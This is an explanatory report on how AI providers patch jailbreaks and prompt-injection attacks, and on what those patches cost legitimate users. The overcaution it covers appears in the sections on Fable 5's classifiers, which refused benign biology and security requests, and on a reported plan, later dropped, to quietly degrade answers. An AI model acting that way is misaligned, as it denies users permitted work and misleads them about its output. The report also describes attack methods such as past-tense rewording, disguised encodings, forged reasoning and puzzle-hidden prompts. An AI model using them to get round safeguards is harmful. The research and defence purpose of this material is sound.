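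The 88% success rate for GPT-4o depends on a lenient judge. The rate was 65% when a second model judged the answers and 73% under a simple rule-based check. With the o1 models, which reason at length before answering, many of the "successful" answers were too general to help an attacker much. Even so, the past tense also helped requests get past a separate safeguard, OpenAI's filter on requests to o1, which blocked 78% of the plain requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

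The idea persisted after GPT-4o. The jailbreak in the CERT note on ChatGPT also relied on confusion about time, and OpenAI received that report five months after the past-tense paper appeared. *PAST2HARM* (2026) extends the past-tense attack to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Its judge decides whether each answer counts as a jailbreak and also rates how harmful it is, which deals with the problem of vague answers.

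### The same technique with new requests

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried to fix this weakness by using OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. They tested the model on the other 50. To keep it from refusing everything, they added different amounts of ordinary conversation to the training data, and they measured how often it wrongly refused 100 harmless requests about the same topics.

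| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The patch therefore held completely on new requests, but it also made the model wrongly refuse more often. The mildest mix seems to offer the best trade-off, since it cut successful attacks by two-thirds and added only three percentage points of wrong refusals. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve the trade-off. The test used only past-tense attacks, so it doesn't show whether the model also became more resistant to other rewordings.

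Newer studies mostly find that a patch for a technique also covers requests outside its training set. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) tested a detector on harmful goals that its developers had left out when setting it up, and in most cases its accuracy fell only slightly. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports a similar result for an older model that takes images. Its defence corrects the change a jailbreak causes in the model's activations. The researchers measured that change on one category of harm, such as financial harm or self-harm, and tested the defence on four others. Average success rates stayed within 1.8 percentage points of the rates with the standard version of the defence.

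*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, by Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), provides the best evidence from a live product. They describe a guard sold by the security company Sangfor Technologies, where some of them work. Between April and June 2026, the company retrained the guard six times, each time on a threat it had missed in customers' traffic. Three of the threats were jailbreak techniques: rewriting requests in classical Chinese, using role play, and disguising requests in mathematical symbols.

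For each technique, Ming and colleagues also built a test from an attack that other researchers had published, and kept that attack out of training. They report F1 scores, which account for both missed attacks and false alarms and have a maximum of 100. Training on classical Chinese from customers' traffic raised the score on the published version from 74.8 to 94.0. Scores rose from 88.6 to 98.0 for role play and from 77.3 to 92.4 for mathematical symbols. Like the 15-fold reduction on variants in *Rapid Response*, these results suggest that a provider can block most versions of a technique without seeing them all.

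### Techniques missing from the training data

The same retraining history shows how well the guard handled techniques before it was trained on them. The table gives its F1 score on each of the three techniques after every round. The rounds on misinformation and gambling covered new subjects rather than new techniques.

| Latest addition to the training data | Classical Chinese | Role play | Mathematical symbols |
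|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original guard) | 72.7 | 84.1 | 58.0 |
| Classical Chinese | 96.7 | 86.8 | 57.4 |
| Misinformation about territory | 96.1 | 84.8 | 62.9 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 95.6 | 87.1 | 64.7 |
| Gambling | 95.2 | 87.3 | 66.6 |
| Role play | 96.4 | 98.4 | 68.7 |
| Mathematical symbols | 96.2 | 97.9 | 97.0 |

Five rounds of training on other threats raised the score on the mathematical-symbols technique by about 11 points, and one round on that technique added another 28. Old patches kept working through the later rounds because Sangfor kept all the earlier examples in the training data, but each new technique remained a weakness until someone noticed it.

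The early score for role play is misleading. Before it was trained on role-play attacks, the original guard caught 97.4% of them, but it also blocked 66.9% of harmless role play because it was reacting to the style. After training on both harmful and harmless examples, it caught about as many attacks and blocked only 1.7% of the harmless prompts. Any claim that a classifier recognises unseen attacks therefore needs a false-positive rate measured on harmless prompts of the same kind.

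Other guards have done worse on unfamiliar disguises. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested LlamaGuard, a widely used open model from Meta, on 100 harmful requests. LlamaGuard blocked 72% of the requests in plain form, but 50%, 20% and 12% in three disguises absent from its training. The 12% was for Base64, the encoding that Wei and colleagues had used against GPT-4 two years earlier.

How well a defense holds depends heavily on how unfamiliar the attack technique is. Google DeepMind's preferred probe for cyberattack requests missed only 2.4% of attacks made with publicly known jailbreaks, although Kramár and colleagues had kept those jailbreaks out of its training. It missed 42.5% of new attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written as stories. The story set was harder by design, since an automatic check had confirmed that its attacks produced harmful answers. Another probe missed 3.9% of the stories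 but flagged 44% of very long ordinary prompts.

Some 2026 results are much more encouraging. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts selected components inside the model. When trained only on plain harmful requests, without any jailbreaks, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding two families of jailbreak to the training data raised this only to 96.6%. In both cases, it wrongly refused about 10% of requests in a test designed to provoke such refusals. An average can hide a weak spot, but this is good evidence that a defence can sometimes stop an attack without training on examples of it. Perhaps the defence benefits from working inside the model that has to interpret the disguised request, whereas a small guard like LlamaGuard may not be able to interpret it.

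*Conf-Guard* (2026) reports mixed but mostly favourable results for conversations with several turns. Its detector has a statistical guarantee on errors. This kind of guarantee normally holds only if future attacks resemble those used to set up the detector. The researchers set it up with ten attack strategies and tested it on three others. The guarantee held up quite well, with occasional failures that depended on the underlying classifier.

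### A year of jailbreaks

In most of these tests, researchers choose the new attacks in the laboratory. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, instead used the order in which jailbreaks had become popular with the public. They assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 ordinary ones from February to December 2023. The jailbreaks came mainly from a website where users voted on them, and partly from Shen and colleagues' collection. They trained a detector on the first month's prompts and tracked its performance on the rest.

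The researchers set the detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of ordinary prompts. Without retraining, it caught 95.8% of the later jailbreaks overall and 94.5% of those from the last month. With weekly retraining, it caught 99.7%. The retraining needed no new human labels. Each week the detector classified the new prompts, and the researchers trained the next version on those classifications. This worked as well as using human labels for all the data, because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to catch most of them before it had trained on them.

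However, self-labelling needs enough labelled data to start with. When the researchers began with one week of labelled data and retrained the detector monthly on its own labels, it caught 95.6% at a 0.3% false-positive rate, about the same as without retraining. With human labels, it still caught 99.8%.

A detector that still catches 94.5% of jailbreaks after nine months has generalised rather well, but it misses 5.5%, about 18 times as many as the retrained one. The data make the task easier than it would be in practice. About 3,000 of the prompts came from 76 templates, which the researchers combined with different harmful requests and sampled according to a simple model of how users choose. Many of the later attacks therefore probably paired a new request with a template the retrained detector had already seen. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector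 and don't try to evade it.

The retrained detector performed poorly on techniques that were not in the data. When Piet and colleagues tested it against two automated attacks, it caught 10% of the prompts that produced harmful answers in one attack and 14% in the other. Self-labelling cannot fix this, because the detector would label most of the new attacks as harmless and then train on those wrong labels.

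Piet and colleagues therefore added a monitor that tests what a prompt does. When a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the question, combines it with ten other harmful questions and counts the types of harm in the answers. If it finds at least five, the prompt is probably a universal jailbreak. The monitor caught 51% of the jailbreaks from one of the two automated attacks and 79% from the other. It wrongly flags about 1% of ordinary prompts and can act only after the model has produced a harmful answer, so it is better suited to finding new attacks for the next patch than to blocking them.

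### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) is the most thorough test so far of how defences hold up when attackers adapt. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these, the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four are filters, and two rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

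In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed a prompt, saw how the defended system responded, kept the most promising attempts and revised them. Depending on the defence, the attacker was a language model that rewrote earlier attempts, a model trained by reinforcement learning, a mathematical optimisation method or a person. More than 500 people took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. For most defences, the attack success rate rose above 90%.

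Training on known attacks, as providers do after a jailbreak report, gave almost no protection against adaptive attacks. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed on 100% of the test requests. StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, failed in every case tested. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that prompt injections succeeded against it 2% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time.

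MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, so comparing the two makes the effect of the retraining easy to isolate. On the attack template that comes with the benchmark, the success rate was 35% for the original model and 5% for the retrained one. Under adaptive attack, the rates were 100% and 96%. Retraining raised the median number of queries before a first success from 14 to 37, which is a very small obstacle for an automated attacker.

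Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategies among those their automated search had tried. Familiar tricks in suitable wording were enough, even against defences that had trained on familiar tricks. The team notes that in image recognition, only training that generates new attacks against the model as it learns has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used. OpenAI later applied this idea on a large scale with GPT-Red.

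The results for filters and added instructions depended a good deal on which model they were used with. The table shows how often prompt injections succeeded against two models, first with the benchmark's fixed template and then with the adaptive search.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
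| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

(The Protect AI figures leave out some tasks, so they are not strictly comparable with the others.)

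The adaptive search broke GPT-5 Mini in three-quarters of the scenarios, although the fixed template alone suggested that the model needed no defence. It still held up better than Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row, and with some defences it resisted about half of the attacks. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would break it too, but they did not show this.

Human contestants did better than the automated search. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the contestants together succeeded on all of them and the search on 69%. The best single contestant succeeded on 75%. In one challenge against GPT-5 Mini, only about 0.2% of submissions worked, but hundreds of people were submitting, so at least one still succeeded.

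This was a deliberate worst-case test. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario with no risk of an account ban, and it received the filters' confidence scores, which a provider would normally keep secret. Most of the defences were research systems, and the test did not include Anthropic's classifiers, which held out for five days in the public challenge. The team also skipped designs in which an agent plans its actions before reading any untrusted text, because the attack would fail in most scenarios, though such designs suit only some tasks. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, but their results show that a near-zero score on old attacks is not evidence that a patch will hold.

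### What later tests found

Later comparisons using other attackers have usually also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, but the gap is not always as large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a range of defences on a small open model against the strongest attack of each type. The average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against MetaSecAlign, PIGuard and MELON, which had done well against fixed attacks. That is a serious failure, but the rates are well below the 90% or more that Nasr and colleagues found, and differences in the attackers and models may explain why. The 2026 paper attributes the weakness of adversarial training to a lack of variety in its examples. Better training can help, though. The consistency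 training that Han and colleagues developed blocked about 99% of an adaptive attacker's attacks on held-out requests.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine defended set-ups in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested with their default safety settings, leaked every secret. The only defence that held used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The code could check for the secrets because they were listed in advance, but no such list exists for all the harmful answers a jailbreak might produce.

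The most recent retest suggests that years of patching have had some effect. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed prompt injections had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, attacks saved from a large human contest succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The simpler kinds of adaptive attack had mostly stopped working too. Only one of these had been published for others to reproduce, and it rarely succeeded even on the previous generation of models.

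Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then built a stronger attacker, made up of teams of AI agents that search for an injection in parallel, share notes and can see one another's best attempts. They tested it on 100 scenarios against several open models and four versions of Gemini, which ran without the separate safeguards that Google puts around them. Some injections from the strongest versions of this attacker worked on even the most robust models. Open models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were far less resistant, despite their high scores on tests of general ability.

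The attacker's goal in each scenario was a random, harmless action unrelated to the user's task. A model that carries out such an action might still refuse to steal a password, so the results probably overstate the immediate danger. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to measure whether a model ignores outsiders' instructions rather than whether it can recognise a crime, and they note that an attacker can build a harmful action out of harmless steps. All the models they tested were less resistant to a more capable attacker, which shows that a patch's success rate can become outdated as attackers improve, even if the model stays the same.

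## What patches cost legitimate users

A patch stops variants of a reported attack only if it blocks more than the exact prompt in the report, and some of the extra requests it blocks will be harmless. Training on the attack makes a classifier or model react to features such as the name of a poison, a role-play format or a topic. A variant usually shares some of these features, so the patch can catch it. But a nurse's question about an overdose or a novelist's scene may share them too, and the purpose that separates the nurse from the attacker often doesn't appear in the text. In the past-tense study, for example, the training mixes that stopped every attack also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

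A classifier's threshold creates the same conflict. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.8. A harmful request that scores 0.9 in plain form gets through if a disguise lowers its score by 0.15. If the provider lowers the threshold to 0.5, the disguise has to lower the score by at least 0.4, which is much harder. But the classifier then also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.8.

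### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this zone the "safety margin". Only requests that look very clearly safe avoid it. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. Two of these are "dual use", meaning useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
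|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
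| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs, installing updates | Allow, though the margin catches some |

For Fable 5, Anthropic blocked a much wider margin of requests as a precaution than for any earlier launch, so that it could offer the model's other abilities to the public. The margin also limits what a minor jailbreak achieves, because a prompt that gets just past the classifier's boundary reaches only requests within the margin. According to Anthropic, the Amazon finding reached only such requests. The margin doesn't protect against a universal jailbreak.

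The patch for the Amazon technique shows why it is hard to block a jailbreak without also blocking legitimate requests. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities by asking it to fix code. A developer with a faulty program asks for nearly the same thing, and a good answer to either request points out the flaw and corrects it. A classifier that reliably blocks the technique is therefore likely to block some ordinary repairs. Anthropic acknowledged these extra blocks but did not publish how many there were. It lists debugging as a benign use, so these blocks are errors even by its own standards.

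Security professionals were complaining before that patch. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post, according to SC Media. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, said that asking the model to "write secure code" set off the safeguards.

### What happens to a blocked request

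Anthropic's own apps normally send a blocked request to a less capable model, a switch the company calls a fallback. At launch, Anthropic used Opus 4.8 for all fallbacks, arguing that an answer from a good older model is far better than a refusal. By August, blocked biology requests were going to the newer Opus 5, while cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation so they can reword the message or send it to another model.

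Developers who use the API have to set up fallbacks themselves. Otherwise the API returns an empty answer marked as a refusal, with the category of the classifier that blocked the request. This matters most for agents, because a single refusal can stop a long job. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5 scored zero on every task in which its safeguards intervened. Legitimate users may also pay for requests that Anthropic blocks by mistake. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, including biology requests.

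According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic originally planned to make answers subtly worse, without telling the user, when a prompt seemed aimed at developing a competing frontier model. AI researchers objected that they could no longer trust their own tests of the model. Anthropic dropped the plan a day after the launch and switched to a visible fallback. Telling users lets them recognise and report a classifier's errors, though it doesn't make the classifier more accurate.

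### How rare attacks make false positives add up

Even an accurate classifier blocks far more legitimate requests than attacks if attacks are rare. In an invented example, a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its classifier catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the legitimate requests. Each day it stops 99 attacks and blocks about 40,000 legitimate requests, or about 404 for every attack it stops.

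If *a* is the share of requests that are attacks, *c* the share of attacks caught and *f* the false-positive rate, the number of legitimate requests blocked per attack stopped is

*f*(1 − *a*) / (*c* · *a*)

The table shows how this ratio changes with each error rate.

| Attacks caught | Legitimate requests wrongly blocked | Attacks stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
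| 99% | 0.4% | 99 | 40,000 | 404 |
| 99.9% | 0.4% | 99.9 | 40,000 | 400 |
| 90% | 0.4% | 90 | 40,000 | 444 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 50 | 40,000 | 800 |
| 99% | 4% | 99 | 400,000 | 4,040 |
| 99% | 0.04% | 99 | 4,000 | 40 |

The ratio is proportional to the false-positive rate, but once the classifier catches most attacks, catching more hardly changes it. A false-positive rate of 0.4% is not unusually high. The second of the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers systems raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

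A patch should be judged by how many more legitimate requests it blocks for each additional attack it stops. Suppose a service receives 100 attacks and about 10 million legitimate requests a day. If a patch raises the catch rate from 90% to 99% and the false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.4%, it stops nine more attacks a day and blocks about 20,000 more legitimate requests. That is roughly 2,200 for each additional attack stopped, far worse than the patched filter's overall average of 404. Whether the patch is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents. Briefly blocking 2,200 people is easier to defend when it stops a serious step towards a biological weapon than when it withholds a widely published recipe. Attackers can also try again, so blocking an attempt doesn't always prevent the harm.

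A second classifier can greatly improve the ratio, because attacks make up a much larger share of the requests that reach it. If it examined only the 40,099 flagged requests, caught 99% of the attacks among them and wrongly blocked 1% of the others, the system would stop 98 attacks and block 400 legitimate requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor released in September, describes such a system for cybersecurity, based on the company's earlier cascade with a probe. The real gain is smaller than in the example, because the second classifier is more likely to flag harmless requests that the first one flagged.

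Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, this includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false positive. The figure is also per session, and a session may contain many requests, so it can't be compared with the 0.4% in the example. An average is also a poor guide to any particular user's experience, because someone who never asks about biology or security may see no false positives while a biology student sees them constantly.

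### Testing the requests closest to an attack

General ability tests and samples of everyday traffic can miss a patch's side effects, which are most likely in harmless requests that resemble the attack. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested such requests directly. They collected 400 cases in which one of eight open models gave real help with a harmful request, and checked each by hand. A language model then wrote 29 similar prompts, called neighbours, for each case.

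Nineteen of the neighbours keep the harmful purpose: ten paraphrases, two translations, three changes of punctuation, three misspelt or ungrammatical versions and one with upper and lower case swapped. The other ten are harmless, with five that keep the structure of the original request but ask for something innocent and five that reuse its alarming words in an innocent question. A good patch makes the model refuse the original and the 19 harmful neighbours but still answer the ten harmless ones.

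Canesse and colleagues tested four patches that change a model's activations as it runs and leave its learned parameters alone. The simplest, Activation Steering (AST), adds a fixed list of numbers associated with refusing:

*h*′ = *h* + *αr*

Here *h* is the model's activations at one layer, *r* is the direction that makes refusal more likely, and *α* sets the strength of the change. AST makes this change for every prompt. Conditional Activation Steering (CAST) makes it only when the activations resemble those for harmful prompts. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer adjust it to each prompt. The table gives averages over four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 50 failures from each. The last column gives the average change on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

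| Patch | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours not refused | MMLU, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 98.4% | – |
| AST | 90.2% | 51.5% | −16.5 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | −6.0 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | −7.0 |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.3% | −1.3 |

AST blocked the most attacks, but it also made the models refuse almost half of the harmless neighbours. General-knowledge scores were a poor guide to these refusals too. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST lowered the MMLU score by 0.07 points, but the share of harmless neighbours that the model didn't refuse fell from 97.1% to 70.8%.

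The causes of the wrong refusals varied. On the same Llama model, AlphaSteer reacted mostly to a request's structure and very little to alarming words, whereas CAST on Gemma 3 4B reacted more to the words. A provider that tested only one kind of harmless request that resembles a harmful one could therefore miss most of the wrong refusals.

The trade-off also depends partly on the technique. On Gemma, AST and AdaSteer refused almost the same share of harmful prompts (87.1% and 87.6%), but AST let through only 28.4% of the harmless neighbours, compared with 86.7% for AdaSteer. No method was best on every model, though. On the much larger Llama 4 Scout, AlphaSteer refused the largest share of harmful prompts but also the largest share of harmless ones, while AST was among the methods that refused the fewest harmless prompts.

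These rates are much higher than ordinary users would experience, because the harmless neighbours resemble attacks by design. Canesse and colleagues also used a larger pool of prompts to fit each method to a model, so the experiment is more a test of a general patch for harmful requests than of a quick fix for one report. The same 29 neighbours would test a retrained classifier just as well.

### Loosening Fable 5's biology rules

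Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology requests, far more than a margin around known attacks. The company worried that well-resourced groups could use the model for dangerous research, and harmful and beneficial work in biology can look alike. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

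Harmless requests soon set off the biology filter. When Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch, it handed the question to the older model, though this was fixed within days. The software engineer Addy Osmani listed other requests that triggered the filter, including "What is a cell?", one for help with nicotine withdrawal and one for a clinical-trial statistics calculator. Anthropic had chosen the broad biology block before the government intervened, although Osmani suspected that the export-control review had made the filter so sensitive. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that some users' sessions stopped mid-task and that the excessive blocking had become a running joke.

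In June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test, gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 exam questions from MMLU, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked 43 of them (36%), and Opus 4.8 answered them all. Fable 5 blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology (including one about natural selection in giraffes), 11 in virology, nine in college chemistry and eight in college medicine. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. The write-up concludes that the classifier treated school biology more harshly than virology, but with only 15 questions per subject, the difference between 15 and 11 could be chance. The near-total block on school biology is clear enough, and it matches what Anthropic said it intended.

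Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the correction, which the company announced in August. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across the company's products. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now get through far more often. Virology, toxicology and molecular design questions still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug development.

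If wrongful blocks fell by 85% in the invented example while the classifier caught as many attacks, the ratio would drop from 404 to about 61. Anthropic hasn't shown that its new classifier catches as many attacks as the old one. It wrote that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but gave no rate for missed attacks before or after the change. In August, Anthropic used the 85% figure for the fall in all biology-related fallbacks, but its *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, applies the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

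Fable 5.1 brought a similar correction in cybersecurity, with about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of the drop came from a rule change that lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5.1 still blocks writing exploits and searching for flaws in compiled programs, where the source code is unavailable. By September, the rules therefore permitted most of what the Amazon researchers had obtained in June. Fable 5.1 still blocks more defensive coding than Opus 5 does, and Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin because the model is better at hacking.

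To help professionals who are still blocked, Anthropic checks the user as well as the request. Vetted biologists and security workers can apply for Mythos, the version with looser safeguards. Attackers should be rarer among verified users, so blocking this group's ambiguous requests would stop fewer attacks for the same number of false positives. In September, however, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company had expanded both verification programmes by November but kept strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards on the public model.

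## Whether repeated patching can ever be enough

The claim that patching works can mean two things. One is that a provider who keeps patching will eventually remove every jailbreak. The other is that each round of patching makes jailbreaks harder to find, until finding one takes more resources than most attackers have. There are good arguments against the first claim, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises to remove every jailbreak. Some measurements support the second, but they cover few models and vary greatly with the kind of harm.

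### Models identify speakers by style

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, July 2026) offers an explanation of why training on past attacks never seems to be enough. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's messages, web pages and its own reasoning notes as one stream of tokens. The provider's software puts labels called role tags around each part, and these tags are supposed to determine how much authority the text has. A model should follow its user's instructions but treat a web page only as information.

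Suppose a web page contains a hidden command to upload a file of passwords. A model that recognises the text as part of a web page will ignore the command, however the attacker words it. A model may also ignore the command because it resembles attacks from its training, but then an unfamiliar attack may succeed. Ye and colleagues call the first mechanism role perception and the second attack memorisation, and argue that current models rely on memorisation.

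They tested this with forged reasoning, a class of attack that GPT-Red also discovered. A separate model writes false reasoning notes in the target model's style, and the attacker adds them to a harmful request. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of 313 harmful requests that were plain or used standard jailbreaks. With forged reasoning, the success rate was above 80% on o4-mini and two open models, and between 17% and 52% on three sizes of GPT-5. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% compared with 63%). When another model rewrote the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

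The researchers then examined the models' activations. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a linear probe to recognise the tag. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only what the tags did to the activations. For a token with activations *h*ₜ, the probe estimates

*P*(reasoning | *h*ₜ)

which is the probability that the model represents the token as its own reasoning. In a sample conversation with the correct tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% on average. It scored 83% with no tags at all, and 85% when the tags marked the whole conversation as the user's text. The result was similar for other roles. Across four open models, text in the style of a user's message scored between 76% and 88% as user text even when its tags marked it as the output of a tool.

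These scores also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the command stayed the same while the text around it varied. The success rate rose from 2% where the model's representation of the command least resembled that of user text to 70% where the resemblance was strongest.

If this account is right, each patch adds an entry to a list of known attacks. Jasmine Cui makes this argument in MIT Technology Review's *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* (2026) and points out that no such list can be complete. Adding to the list also has side effects. If a model can't tell its own reasoning from a forgery, learning to distrust forgeries will also make it more suspicious of its own reasoning. A model that learns to be wary of all uploads will sometimes refuse an upload that its user wants.

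Ye and colleagues accept that memorisation works "to a point". It can work quite well against a single known attack, as OpenAI showed when it trained GPT-5.6 to resist most forged reasoning. The probes covered only four open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Cui and Charles Ye told MIT Technology Review that they had since seen similar results with models from Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, but the article gives no figures for these.

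The argument also has a more basic limit, because it applies only to attacks in which text is mistaken for something it isn't. A harmful question in the past tense comes from the user and is recognizable as the user's, so a model with perfect role perception would still have to judge whether to answer it. Better role perception could therefore greatly reduce prompt injection while leaving many jailbreaks unaffected.

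The paper does not prove that role confusion is permanent, and it lists designing and training models with firmer role boundaries as an open problem. Ye was more pessimistic in the MIT Technology Review article and saw a real chance that the problem is "fundamentally unsolvable". The experiments support the narrower conclusion that adding examples of attacks is a poor way to solve it.

### What cryptographers have proved about filters

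Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that some models can't be protected by any external prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model. Their main theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a way of generating attack prompts for it that no such filter can distinguish from the harmless ones.

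The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that take little work to create but a fixed, larger amount of work to solve. In the best-known version, the creator multiplies two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks another number *r*. The solution is

*k* = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Someone who doesn't know *p* and *q* has to square *r*, then square the result, and so on *t* times. Each step needs the previous answer, so extra computers don't help. The creator can take a shortcut by first calculating *e* = 2^*t* mod (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), and then *r*^*e* mod *n*.

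For example, let *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, so that *n* = 77. A solver has to do ten squarings. The creator divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 6 × 10 = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the solution is 2^4 = 16. With very large primes, the creator can choose *t* so that the model has time to finish the squarings but the filter doesn't.

In the proof, the attacker uses *k* to encrypt a harmful request. The encrypted request looks like random digits, which might attract attention, so the attacker hides it in a harmless-looking prompt. A language model makes random choices whenever it writes text, and the attacker has one write the prompt using the encrypted digits in place of the random ones. The filter receives a prompt that is statistically the same as any other. The target model recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

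No ordinary chatbot decrypts the prompts it receives in this way. The theorem proves that such models exist, and Ball and colleagues concede that the one they construct may behave in a "contrived" way. Their model also carries out whatever it decrypts, whereas a commercial model has safety training and might refuse the request after decoding it.

The theorem also does not cover filters that read the model's activations, as Anthropic's and Google's probes do, or filters with as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues proved versions that hold against much stronger filters, but these assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a key that the attacker uses.

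A different theorem limits filters that check answers instead of prompts. For any model, there is a second model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The harm must be hard to recognise from the text, as in the paper's example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. Ball and colleagues note that building an output filter is trivial when harm is easy to recognise, as it would be in plain instructions for making a nerve agent.

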